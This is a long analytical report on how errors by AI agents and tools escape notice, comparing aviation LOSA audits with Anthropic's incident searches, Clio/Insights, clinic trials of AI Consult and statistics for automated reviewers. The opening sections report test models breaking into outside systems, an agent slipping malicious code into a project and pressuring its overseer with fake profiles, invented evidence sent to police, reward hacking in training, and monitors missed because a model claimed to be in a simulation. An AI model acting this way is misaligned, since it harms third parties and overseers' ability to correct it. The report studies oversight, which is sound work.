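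Outsiders also reported one of the most serious Anthropic cases. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. A letter from Rep. Casar's office describes an agent that tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

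### Tests and products

All the cases in the table come from tests or other internal work, not from customers using a finished product, so they are only indirect evidence about deployed systems.

For the breaches, the difference is large. The models were told to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds before release because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later checked those safeguards against the transcripts and concluded that the filters on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three breaches the company had disclosed in July. Anthropic did this check itself, but the conclusion is plausible because the filters are meant to stop this sort of activity.

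The visa forms and the police tip are closer to ordinary use. Nobody had asked those models to attack anything, and filling in web forms is a normal job for an AI agent. A customer's agent that could not open one form might well submit a different one, and the customer might never find out.

It is unclear whether errors would come to light faster in deployed products. A customer who needs the result has a reason to check it, whereas nobody may be waiting for the answer from a test run. But Anthropic had designed or commissioned these tests, stored the transcripts and was free to read them. If errors could go unnoticed for months even then, a company shouldn't assume it would soon hear about errors in its customers' work.

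### Unread, unrecognised or unrecorded

An error can go unnoticed because no record exists, because nobody reads the record, or because somebody reads it and misses the error, and each cause needs a different remedy.

Most of the errors in the table were recorded, but no one had read the records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterward. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a random 1 percent sample would have had roughly a 6 percent chance of including any of them. When Anthropic searched specifically for break-ins, it found all three incidents in about a day.

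One of the unread transcripts contained a warning. According to Anthropic's summary of the January breach, the model broke into other people's systems after it was unable to abort its task. The model had no way to report the problem as a pilot could, and apparently nobody was watching for an attempt to stop. A way to exit the task that also alerted a person might have prevented the breach.

Even a very large search finds only what it was designed to look for. After discovering the fourth breach, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. This search found the four known breaches again and nothing else as severe. Anthropic then looked for milder cases, in which a model had interacted with real websites in ways the company did not intend. These cases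 included the web forms.

The recipients had records too. The State Department held the incomplete applications, and the Philadelphia police had the tip among their spam. But neither agency had an obvious way to tell that these came from an AI company's test, since government websites presumably receive plenty of unfinished forms and junk messages.

Reviewers saw other errors but did not recognise them. Anthropic trains its models partly on practice tasks that reward success, and a faulty task may let a model earn the reward by cheating. Automated monitors flagged some of these tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026 the company was creating tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and in that time flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use for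 problems such as cheating or a broken set-up.

These faults were in the training material rather than in an agent's work for a user, but reviewers of agents' transcripts could easily make the same mistake. Most alerts from the hospital computer program described earlier were false, and people who check such alerts all day will probably dismiss some real ones. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more accurate.

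An automated reviewer can also miss an error by accepting what a model writes about its own situation. Anthropic ran some of its newer monitors on the transcripts of the breaches. They caught all of them except the one that worries the company most, which they missed because the model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation.

People at Anthropic made a similar mistake. By July they knew that something had gone wrong, but they had misread part of the cause. The company described the breaches that month as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, largely because the models had said they believed their targets were simulated. In September it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and reasoned in a biased way about the evidence they had, and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had said.

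A careful reviewer could have missed the error in the police tip too. The instructions prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A reviewer who checked the transcript against that list might have found no broken rule, much as a LOSA roundtable deletes an error if the airline's manual never required the missing action. Sending invented evidence to the police was still an error, because Anthropic plainly did not intend it. A reviewer would have had to think about what the test was for to recognise this.

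Errors that nobody recorded cannot appear in a chronology built from transcripts, so we cannot infer from the table how common they are. Anthropic could search only the runs it had kept. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that developers have trouble observing incidents with open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines with or without keeping a log. They also say that hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, and they want incident reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, not only the original developer.

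Some records do not identify the agent. Transluce could observe the failed attack on the Education Department's website, but the link to OpenAI was presumed.

Outsiders also can't readily see what models do when companies use them internally. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic in August how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, the restricted environment it was supposed to stay in. On September 2, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that the company's reply had not addressed the question. Anthropic may have had no such count, or may have preferred not to share it.

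### Too small for the law

A company may not have to report even a widely known AI error. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, uses the Hugging Face breach as its example. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, but California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

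This is probably because the law, SB 53, covers catastrophes, and a break-in that injures nobody falls far short of one. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities of the breach, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

A threshold based on harm partly measures luck, a weakness it shares with LOSA's mismanagement rate. If the Philadelphia spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent days on a false lead, even though the model's error would have been no worse.

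Federal guidance from October 2026 sets a lower threshold. According to Hoefer, it defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator put in place. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company, and the guidance also covers near misses. Actions that an attacker caused, for instance by hiding instructions in text the agent reads, do not count.

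The Hugging Face breach would qualify under this definition, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like control incidents too. It is debatable whether the model compromised any control in the police tip case, because its instructions never ruled out form submissions. The guidance is also voluntary, so a company can recognise a control incident and still not report it.

Other thresholds depend on the model instead of the harm. New York's RAISE Act defines the models it covers by the computing power and money needed to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that thresholds based on computing power cannot account for agents, and that a law should consider how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. This seems right for the errors discussed here, since a small model with permission to change hospital records could do more damage than a much larger one that only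 answers questions. Matias and Zhang add that the Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, and they suggest reducing the burden of filing reports.

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. That would have covered most of the cases in the table, but it would have done little to shorten the long delays, because a company can report only what it has noticed. Under any of these rules, Anthropic would have reported the January breach in August at the earliest. A lower reporting threshold would help more if companies also had a duty to look for incidents. GovAI's proposal to specify which data developers must preserve is a step towards such a duty, because there would at least be data to examine.

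Very low reporting thresholds have a drawback too, because serious cases would be harder to find if every wrong box an agent filled in led to a report. Hospitals have the same problem with reports of tablets given late.

### Errors at work

Most people who come across an AI error are using the tool for work, not testing it, and the error is a wrong line in a document or a bad suggestion.

ECRI (2026), a US patient safety nonprofit, asked 124 people about AI in healthcare, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one percent said they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34 percent said they had not, and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

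The 35 percent who were unsure may be the most important group, because people who cannot tell whether an output was wrong have nothing to report. Respondents most often encountered ambient scribes (37 percent), which listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes. If a scribe leaves out a symptom, the note may still read well, and only someone who was in the room could know that anything is missing. Auditing the records would not find this error, just as it would not find an injection given incorrectly.

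These figures are not error rates, and they probably don't represent healthcare workers in general. ECRI does not describe how it recruited the respondents. People who had seen a problem with AI may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate the figures, though managers hear mainly about errors their staff notice and report, which would lower them. ECRI published the survey while announcing that its confidential reporting network would now take AI errors, so it had an interest in showing that such reporting was needed. Even if the 124 respondents were a random sample, the 31 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

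The network addresses one common reason people don't report errors, which is that nothing seems to come of reporting them. ECRI says it investigates every submission and tells the sender what it found.

An employee's own mistakes with AI are harder to count. Suppose someone copies a wrong answer from a chatbot into a report for a client. If the employer bans chatbots or disapproves of them, admitting the mistake also means admitting to using one. The employee may correct the error quietly, or may describe it as their own slip, and then the company's records will show an error but not mention AI.

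In an anonymous survey, employees can say whether they conceal their use of AI or the mistakes that result, but the answers are subject to selection bias. People with the most to hide have a reason to skip the survey or deny concealing anything, which lowers the reported rate of concealment. Enthusiastic AI users may be more willing than their colleagues to respond, which could raise it. Employees also can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. Such a survey might show that concealment is common, but not how many errors the concealment hides.

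A better method could be based on the booklets that Küng and colleagues gave to nurses in Bern. For one month, everyone in a department could fill in a similar form after each shift, saying whether an AI tool had given them a wrong answer and what they did about it. They would have to be promised that they wouldn't be punished for using the tool or for the error.

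## How are deployed AI systems observed today?

Nobody seems to have published a programme that applies LOSA to AI systems under that name, although people have applied other ideas from safety engineering to them. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) argues from accident research that whoever controls an AI system must be able to find out what state it is in. That leaves open who should observe the system, which cases they should review, and what they should compare those cases with. AI companies and clinics have answered these questions in very different ways.

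### Reading a random sample by hand

The simplest method is to have people read a random sample of the system's outputs. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, did this with AI Consult, a tool that comments on a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the audit, which followed the launch of the tool's first version in February 2024.

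Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases, with access to the clinician's record before the AI's advice, the advice itself and the final record. They scored the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding) and found no harmful advice. They gave it a 5 in 64 cases, a 4 in 21 and a 3 in 14, and the remaining case had too little documentation to judge.

The audit was much more useful because the reviewers had the record from before and after the AI's advice. They could see what the clinician did with the advice, much as a LOSA observer records how a crew responds to an error. They found many cases where the clinician had ignored advice that was correct and easy to act on. A log of the AI's answers alone would not have shown this.

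But 99 cases are too few to rule out harmful advice in 1 or 2 percent of cases, and the clinics see over 1,000 patients a day. The first version also gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button, which happened in about 60 percent of visits, so the team could not see what the tool would have done in the rest. The reviewers worked for Penda. Like the tool, they had only the written record, so they could not know about a symptom that a clinician never wrote down.

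Reading by hand also exposes whatever the patient or user said. A clinic's quality team has an obvious reason to read medical records, but someone who asks a chatbot about their divorce may not expect anyone at the company to read the conversation.

### Grouping conversations without reading them

In December 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool for studying how people use Claude without showing the conversations to an analyst. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain that privacy concerns and practical difficulties had made such data hard to analyse, and that their solution was to have AI assistants do the reading. Clio works in four steps:

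1. Claude notes certain attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio groups similar conversations.
3. Claude writes a title and a summary for each group.
4. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Clio also drops groups with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the summaries for identifying details before an analyst sees them.

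Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the article announcing the tool, reports on 1 million randomly chosen conversations, more than 10 percent of which were about web and mobile app development. It also compares Clio with Anthropic's existing classifiers, which are programs that flag conversations for breaking the company's rules. Clio and the classifiers broadly agreed about which groups of conversations were worrying, with a correlation of 0.71. But Clio also showed that the classifiers sometimes missed forbidden content when a user asked for a translation, and sometimes flagged job seekers who only wanted advice on their résumés.

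Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Even a careful reviewer reading those transcripts one at a time would probably have missed the network.

However, most of these findings are about what users did. An analyst can see from a group's title what people asked for, but can't tell whether Claude answered correctly without something to compare the answer with.

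Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR used it to run their own studies in a pilot programme. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote a fixed set of questions, such as whether the assistant disagrees with the user at any point, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The tool then grouped or counted the answers, and the researchers saw only the categories and their sizes.

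The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the user set the direction while Claude assisted, and users generally adapted what it produced instead of copying it word for word. So Claude's mistakes can often matter, but users also have a chance to catch them. None of the three groups set out to measure how often Claude was wrong.

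Insights would be a poor tool for detecting unreported errors, at least in its open-ended form. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even when nothing went wrong. The summaries then tend to make minor problems sound serious. A correct answer given without hedging may be grouped under "overconfidence". A LOSA observer avoids this problem because the form lets them record a flight with no errors.

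The only published accuracy figure for Clio comes from a 2024 check in which Anthropic reviewed results by hand and found that about 3 percent of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description. That check covered only the topics of conversations, which are easier to judge than whether Claude behaved well. Two runs on the same data will also produce different groups. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and an explicit "nothing notable" option for questions that require a judgement on every conversation.

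### What confidentiality costs

Because nobody can read the conversations behind a category, a badly worded question can produce a false result that is hard to detect. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. The company's own researchers revise their questions over several weeks to deal with this problem. The outside groups could not do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

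The researchers practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read and check. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's ordinary traffic, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories when applied to Claude's users.

The minimum group size can also hide rare errors. If Claude makes the same unusual mistake for five people, the software may drop that group or merge it with another. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. They failed, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic therefore plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, which will protect people better but will probably hide more of the rare errors, and these may be the most serious.

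The pilot also left out a large part of Claude's use. It included no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers, so it covered none of the agents that companies build on the API. The coding conversations came only from consumers who had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data to improve its models, and people with sensitive work are presumably less likely to opt in.

Anthropic also removed or edited results covering 3 to 4 percent of the conversations it reviewed for each group, mainly to avoid revealing how users had got around Claude's safeguards. It told the researchers which categories it had changed and why. This is probably the least important restriction for a study of ordinary errors.

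Confidentiality towards outsiders does not protect users from Anthropic itself. Anthropic said in 2024 that its enforcement staff can start from a suspicious group, identify the accounts behind it and act against them. Only staff who need this access for enforcement have it, and the company said it did not penalise anyone automatically based on Clio's results. The arrangement is reasonable because a company has to be able to stop spammers, but it is close to the opposite of what airlines promise. Klinect and colleagues wrote in 2003 that they knew of no pilot whom an airline had disciplined over something an observer saw on more than 2,200 LOSA flights.

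The conflict matters less when Claude makes the error. A user who got a wrong tax answer has broken no rule, and might well be glad if somebody noticed.

### Automated reviewers for agents

Privacy is a smaller obstacle when a company studies its own employees' use of AI, so the company can keep whole sessions and have a model read them. OpenAI does this with its internal coding agents, and people then check the sessions the model flags as suspicious.

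This arrangement makes good use of people's time, but if they read only the sessions that the model found suspicious, they will discover its false alarms but not the errors it missed. To find some of those, they would also have to read a random sample of the sessions it passed as normal. Some errors also don't look suspicious. If an agent misunderstands a request and neatly edits the wrong file, a reviewer may see nothing suspicious, especially if they can't tell which file the user meant.

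Testing an automated reviewer on cases with known answers can show what it misses. METR did something similar in the pilot, though it studied productivity, not errors. It had Claude read about 250,000 conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. METR checked such estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and Anthropic reports that the two were correlated.

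A correlation doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate, because estimates that were all double the true times would still correlate perfectly with them. But the company could test error detection the same way, by giving the reviewer sessions that people had already read closely and counting how many of the known errors it found.

In the Penda study, physicians and a model, GPT-4.1, both reviewed patient visits without being involved in the care. The physicians found 13 percent fewer treatment errors and 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had AI Consult than among those who did not. In GPT-4.1's reviews, the reductions were 22 percent for treatment errors and 19 percent for diagnostic errors.

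It isn't clear whether the physicians' ratings or GPT-4.1's were closer to the truth. Random mistakes in the physicians' ratings would obscure a real difference, so a more consistent model might detect it better. However, OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, so GPT-4.1 may have given higher ratings to the kind of decision that a related model had recommended. A company that uses one of its models to review another has the same problem.

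Reviewers who read one session at a time can also miss errors that develop over several. Kasneci and Kasneci give the example of agents with memory, which may save something misleading in one session and treat it as fact in a later one. Each session might look fine by itself. It may be better to sample everything such an agent did for one user over, say, a week.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, an AI system runs on real cases, but the people making the decisions don't see its output. Researchers can then compare what the system would have advised with what people did without it.

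From January to April 2025, Penda ran a trial with a silent half, using the second version of AI Consult. This version automatically checks the record whenever the clinician finishes a key part, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

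Penda randomly assigned half the clinicians at each clinic to use the tool. For the other half, it ran silently and logged the alerts they would have seen. The main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check of some part of the record still produced a red alert.

After the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer visits in red than clinicians in the silent group, who saw none. Penda checked the red alerts and found that they were generally good, so the problem was that clinicians were not acting on them. Without the silent group, Penda might have credited the tool with every problem that clinicians fixed, including those they would have fixed anyway.

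Penda responded with coaching, and the left-in-red rate fell substantially. Over the whole study, the share of visits that began with a red alert also fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the problems in advance. That seems likely, but clinicians may also have learned to write records that don't set off the tool.

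An alert in a silent trial shows only that the tool and the clinician disagree, so an independent reviewer still has to decide which was right. Silent trials also raise an ethical problem, because a warning about a dangerous prescription can't help the patient if nobody sees it. Even LOSA observers may speak up in an emergency. Penda could reasonably answer that it ran the trial because nobody yet knew whether the tool helped.

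### Watching clinicians at work

A silent trial cannot show how people behave once they can see the advice, so Penda's staff also shadowed clinicians at every clinic during the first month. They found that AI Consult had become too slow to give advice in time because so many clinicians were using it at once, a fault that earlier testing had missed. Penda rewrote the software and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

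Penda also learned from talking to clinicians that some wrote up visits afterwards, so a patient might already have collected the medicine when the tool objected to it. The advice in the transcript could be good, but someone would have to know what was happening in the clinic to see that it was useless.

To measure errors in care, the researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits and gave the records to 108 outside physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians rated the history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment on five-point scales, with 1 or 2 counting as a clinically meaningful error. They did not know that the study involved an AI tool. For about a quarter of the visits, two physicians gave independent ratings so that the researchers could check their agreement.

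| Part of the visit | Fewer errors with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

Together, the two columns imply that roughly a third of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error.

OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool, which is a good safeguard against favouring it. But they saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller records. Some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, may therefore be better note-taking instead of better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference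 that was not statistically significant.

The ratings also measured the clinicians' errors, not the tool's. To find harm caused by AI Consult during the trial, Penda relied on its ordinary patient safety reports, which showed no case in which the advice had actively caused harm. That is weak evidence, because hospital staff elsewhere report few of the errors that occur.

### Checking AI-written notes

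Ambient AI scribes write the record, so a reviewer needs another source to check it against. Researchers have tried several sources, and their choice largely determines which errors they can find.

One medical group asked its clinicians to audit random notes of their own visits and report what they found. According to *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, invented content and omissions were infrequent, and the clinicians considered the tool safe as long as they examined each note before submitting it. This method costs little and needs no recording, but the clinician has to remember what the patient said and is more or less checking their own work. According to the study, independent validation is difficult because the underlying models are proprietary and differ between products.

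*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports an outpatient trial that compared AI notes with clinicians' own notes of the same appointments. The AI notes scored higher for overall quality, 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6. They were better organised and more thorough, but scored slightly lower for accuracy, 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. With only 18 pairs of notes, the accuracy gap comes to about three points in total and could easily be chance. Still, a high total score can hide a false statement, the most important problem, in a note that is otherwise well organised and thorough.

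A recording allows a much firmer comparison. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* used video recordings of simulated conversations about patients' medicines to compare the output of a scribe that could see as well as hear with a version written by a person. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, or about 2 percent, recording 36 incorrectly and omitting 10. Nine of the errors were wrong dates of birth. In another, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies, which could do far more damage than all nine wrong dates together.

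Even an accurate recording can mislead a reviewer who doesn't know what the patient meant. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products in simulated visits with an interpreter who made 20 errors. One product repeated 11 of them in its notes, and the other repeated 12. They repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in interpreting the clinician, presumably because they also recorded the clinician's original words. A reviewer who checked the notes against the interpreter's version would have marked most of the repeated errors as correct.

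Simulated visits let researchers know exactly what was said without compromising any real patient's privacy. They are also probably easier than real visits, in which people interrupt each other and children cry. The error rates may therefore be lower than in real clinics, though the interpreter study included errors on purpose, which would push its rate up.

Studies also differ in what they count. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of AI scribes, notes that some studies report rates of around 1 to 3 percent for invented or false content, but that some count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions. Including omissions makes a large difference because they seem to be nearly universal. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a comparison of six products for primary care, every product left something out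 at least once.

Clinicians who correct an AI-drafted note before signing it are also checking the AI, but only for that patient. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this real-time oversight and distinguishes it from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system. A hospital could do some systemic oversight by saving each draft and comparing it with the signed note. This would cost very little, but it would reveal only the errors that busy clinicians noticed.

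### How close this comes to LOSA

Of these practices, the Insights pilot and Penda's 2025 trial can be compared with LOSA in the most detail.

| LOSA characteristic | Anthropic Insights pilot | Penda trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal operations | Yes, random conversations | Yes, real visits, with a random sample for rating |
| 2. Anonymous, confidential collection | Researchers see only categories and counts | No patient identifiers for raters, but Penda tracked individual clinicians |
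| 3. Voluntary participation | Coding users had opted in to data use | Patients gave general consent and could withdraw |
| 4. Joint sponsorship | Anthropic and the researchers | Penda and OpenAI, with approval from Kenyan authorities |
| 5. Safety-targeted form | Fixed questions, but not designed to find errors | Rating scales and a list of possible errors |
| 6. Trusted and trained observers | Claude | Physicians whom OpenAI selected and the study trained |
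| 7. Trusted data collection site | Anthropic's own servers | Penda's own records system |
| 8. Data-cleaning roundtable | Staff check the descriptions but not the conversations | Second rating for a quarter of the sampled visits |
| 9. Targets drawn from the data | Left to whoever uses the results | Fewer visits left in red |
| 10. Feedback | Public summary data | Individual scores for clinicians |

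Both did well on sampling because neither waited for a complaint or an alert before looking at a case. OpenAI's review of coding agents depends on such alerts, so it is more like an airline's search of flight data than LOSA. The medical group's audit of scribes sampled notes at random but had no separate observer.

Independence is the weaker point. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information, and developers that share private data can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Insights pilot gave researchers more freedom to publish. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but it could not block findings because it disliked them. However, Anthropic chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis, kept all the conversations and had the final say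 over which results to share. An airline also chooses and pays for its LOSA, but the forms go to a joint appointee or an outside body.

Penda differs most from LOSA in its feedback. It gave each clinician with the tool a personal left-in-red rate and showed how they ranked against their colleagues. Penda meant this as encouragement, and it seems to have worked. But Klinect and colleagues warn that an audit that pilots don't trust is just a more elaborate check flight, and personal rankings could easily lose that trust at an airline. Rankings also give clinicians a reason to satisfy the tool even when they think it is wrong.

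Neither programme has a real equivalent of the agreement in which an airline promises its pilots not to use observations for discipline. AI companies lack a union to sign one, but Klinect and colleagues advise airlines without a pilots' association to seek the support of a representative group of pilots. Similarly, a company that reads its employees' coding sessions could ask a group of those employees to agree the terms before it starts reading.

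## How many cases must be observed?

Penda's reviewers found no harmful advice in the 99 cases they could judge, but that doesn't prove the tool never gave any. A small sample can easily miss rare errors, so ruling them out takes a very large one.

### Samples with no errors

Imagine an airline whose observers watch 50 random flights and never see a particular error. If the error occurred on 10 percent of all flights, the chance of 50 clean ones in a row would be about 0.5 percent, so a rate that high is hard to believe. At 2 percent, the chance would be 36 percent, so that rate is quite possible. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean sample only 5 percent of the time, and call it the 95 percent upper bound. For a sample of n cases:

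(1 − error rate)ⁿ = 0.05, so the upper bound is about 3 ÷ n

This gives roughly 6 percent for 50 flights and 3 percent for Penda's 99 cases. At the clinics' volume, 3 percent could have meant harmful advice in almost 20 visits a day.

By the same formula, the airline would have to observe about 30,000 flights to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 10,000 flights. That is more flights than the LOSA archive held in 2013. The FAA's minimum of 50 flights per aircraft type is therefore enough to detect common errors such as missed callouts, but far too few to reliably detect rare ones.

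The rule of three also applies to reviewers. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 100 computer-generated test conversations, a human analyst confirmed 23 defects, while the agent's automated quality gate flagged nothing. Three divided by 23 is 0.13, so the gate might still catch up to 13 percent of such defects. The divisor is the number of defects, not conversations, so when errors are rare, measuring how many a reviewer catches requires many conversations.

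A sample that does contain errors also leaves uncertainty about the true error rate. Klinect reports that unstable approaches fell from 11 to 4 percent of flights and applies those rates to a year of about 182,500 flights, which gives 20,075 unstable approaches before and 7,300 after. The slides include no margin of error. If the second audit had covered 300 flights (an invented number), 4 percent would be 12 flights, and the plausible range would be about 4,200 to 12,500 unstable approaches a year. Klinect is more careful with very small counts, and gives "NC" instead of a percentage for ground navigation, where crews mismanaged 6 of 9 errors.

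### Correcting an automated reviewer

Most companies couldn't afford to pay people to read 30,000 transcripts, so they would probably use an automated reviewer. Its accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of errors it flags, and specificity is the share of error-free transcripts it passes.

A hypothetical company has 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which contain an error. Its reviewer has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent.

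| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Passed | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only about one flag in twelve marks a real error. If the company used the flagged share of cases as its error rate, it would report 1.089 percent, almost eleven times the true rate of 0.1 percent.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in two steps. The flagged share consists of real errors that the reviewer catches and false alarms:

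flagged share = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives:

error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the invented numbers, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, which is correct.

But the company wouldn't know the specificity exactly. If it assumed 98.9 percent instead of 99, the numerator would be 0.01089 + 0.989 − 1 = −0.00011, and the estimated error rate would be about −0.012 percent, or minus 12 errors. If it assumed 99.1 percent, the estimate would be 212 errors, more than twice the true number. People would have to read about 38,000 error-free transcripts to measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, and by then they could have estimated the error rate directly, without the reviewer.

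Negative estimates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended products existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the specificity was estimated from only 3 human-labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of peer review comments made a similar point. It matched the human labels on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its false alarm rate was about 3.2 percent. The study set the corrected share to zero whenever the model labelled fewer than 3.2 percent of pairs as similar. This avoids a negative share, but a zero produced this way doesn't prove that there were no similar pairs.

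The correction fails if the reviewer flags nothing, because there are no flags to scale up. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with the coffee agent. In a later set of 220 conversations, the underlying model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of them, but the quality gate passed all 220 because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A company should check what triggers a flag before it is reassured by a low count.

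Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate a margin of error for the corrected rate. In one of their examples, about 200 human-labelled cases are enough for a range less than 10 percentage points wide. A range that wide is useful for a model that gets a third of its answers wrong, but not for one with an error rate of 0.1 percent. They recommend labelling a small pilot set first, then choosing how many more right and wrong answers to label. When errors are rare, their formula implies that nearly all the extra labels should go to error-free cases, because most of the uncertainty in the result comes from the estimate of specificity.

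The reviewer's accuracy may also change when the model under review changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade biology answers from two smaller models. One judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's, measured as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where zero is no better than chance. Using one model's calibration for both could make the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. The same could happen when a company compares this month's model with last month's, so it should measure the reviewer's accuracy again after each update.

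### Weighting a sample of suspicious cases

The hypothetical company would do better to have people read all 1,089 flagged transcripts. Those readers would find the 90 real errors, and the reviewer's specificity would no longer matter. The company would still not know how many errors are in the 98,911 transcripts that the reviewer passed.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate among passed transcripts as the overall error rate × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ the share passed. Here it is about 0.01 percent, or 10 errors. People would have to read about 26,000 of the passed transcripts for a 95 percent chance of finding even one. But if they read 2,000 at random and found none, the upper bound would be 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15 percent, which is about 150 errors among all the passed transcripts. After reading just over 3,000 transcripts, the company could then estimate that it had between 90 and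 about 240 errors in total. A purely random sample of that size would probably contain about three errors, leaving a range of roughly 20 to 280.

Suppose an alert marks 100 of 1,000 agent runs as suspicious, and people read 50 of those and 50 of the other 900. If both groups contain errors, each error has to count for the number of runs it represents.

| Group | Runs | Read | Errors found | Each run read represents | Estimated errors |
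|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2 runs | 40 |
| Other | 900 | 50 | 1 | 18 runs | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 21 | | 58 |

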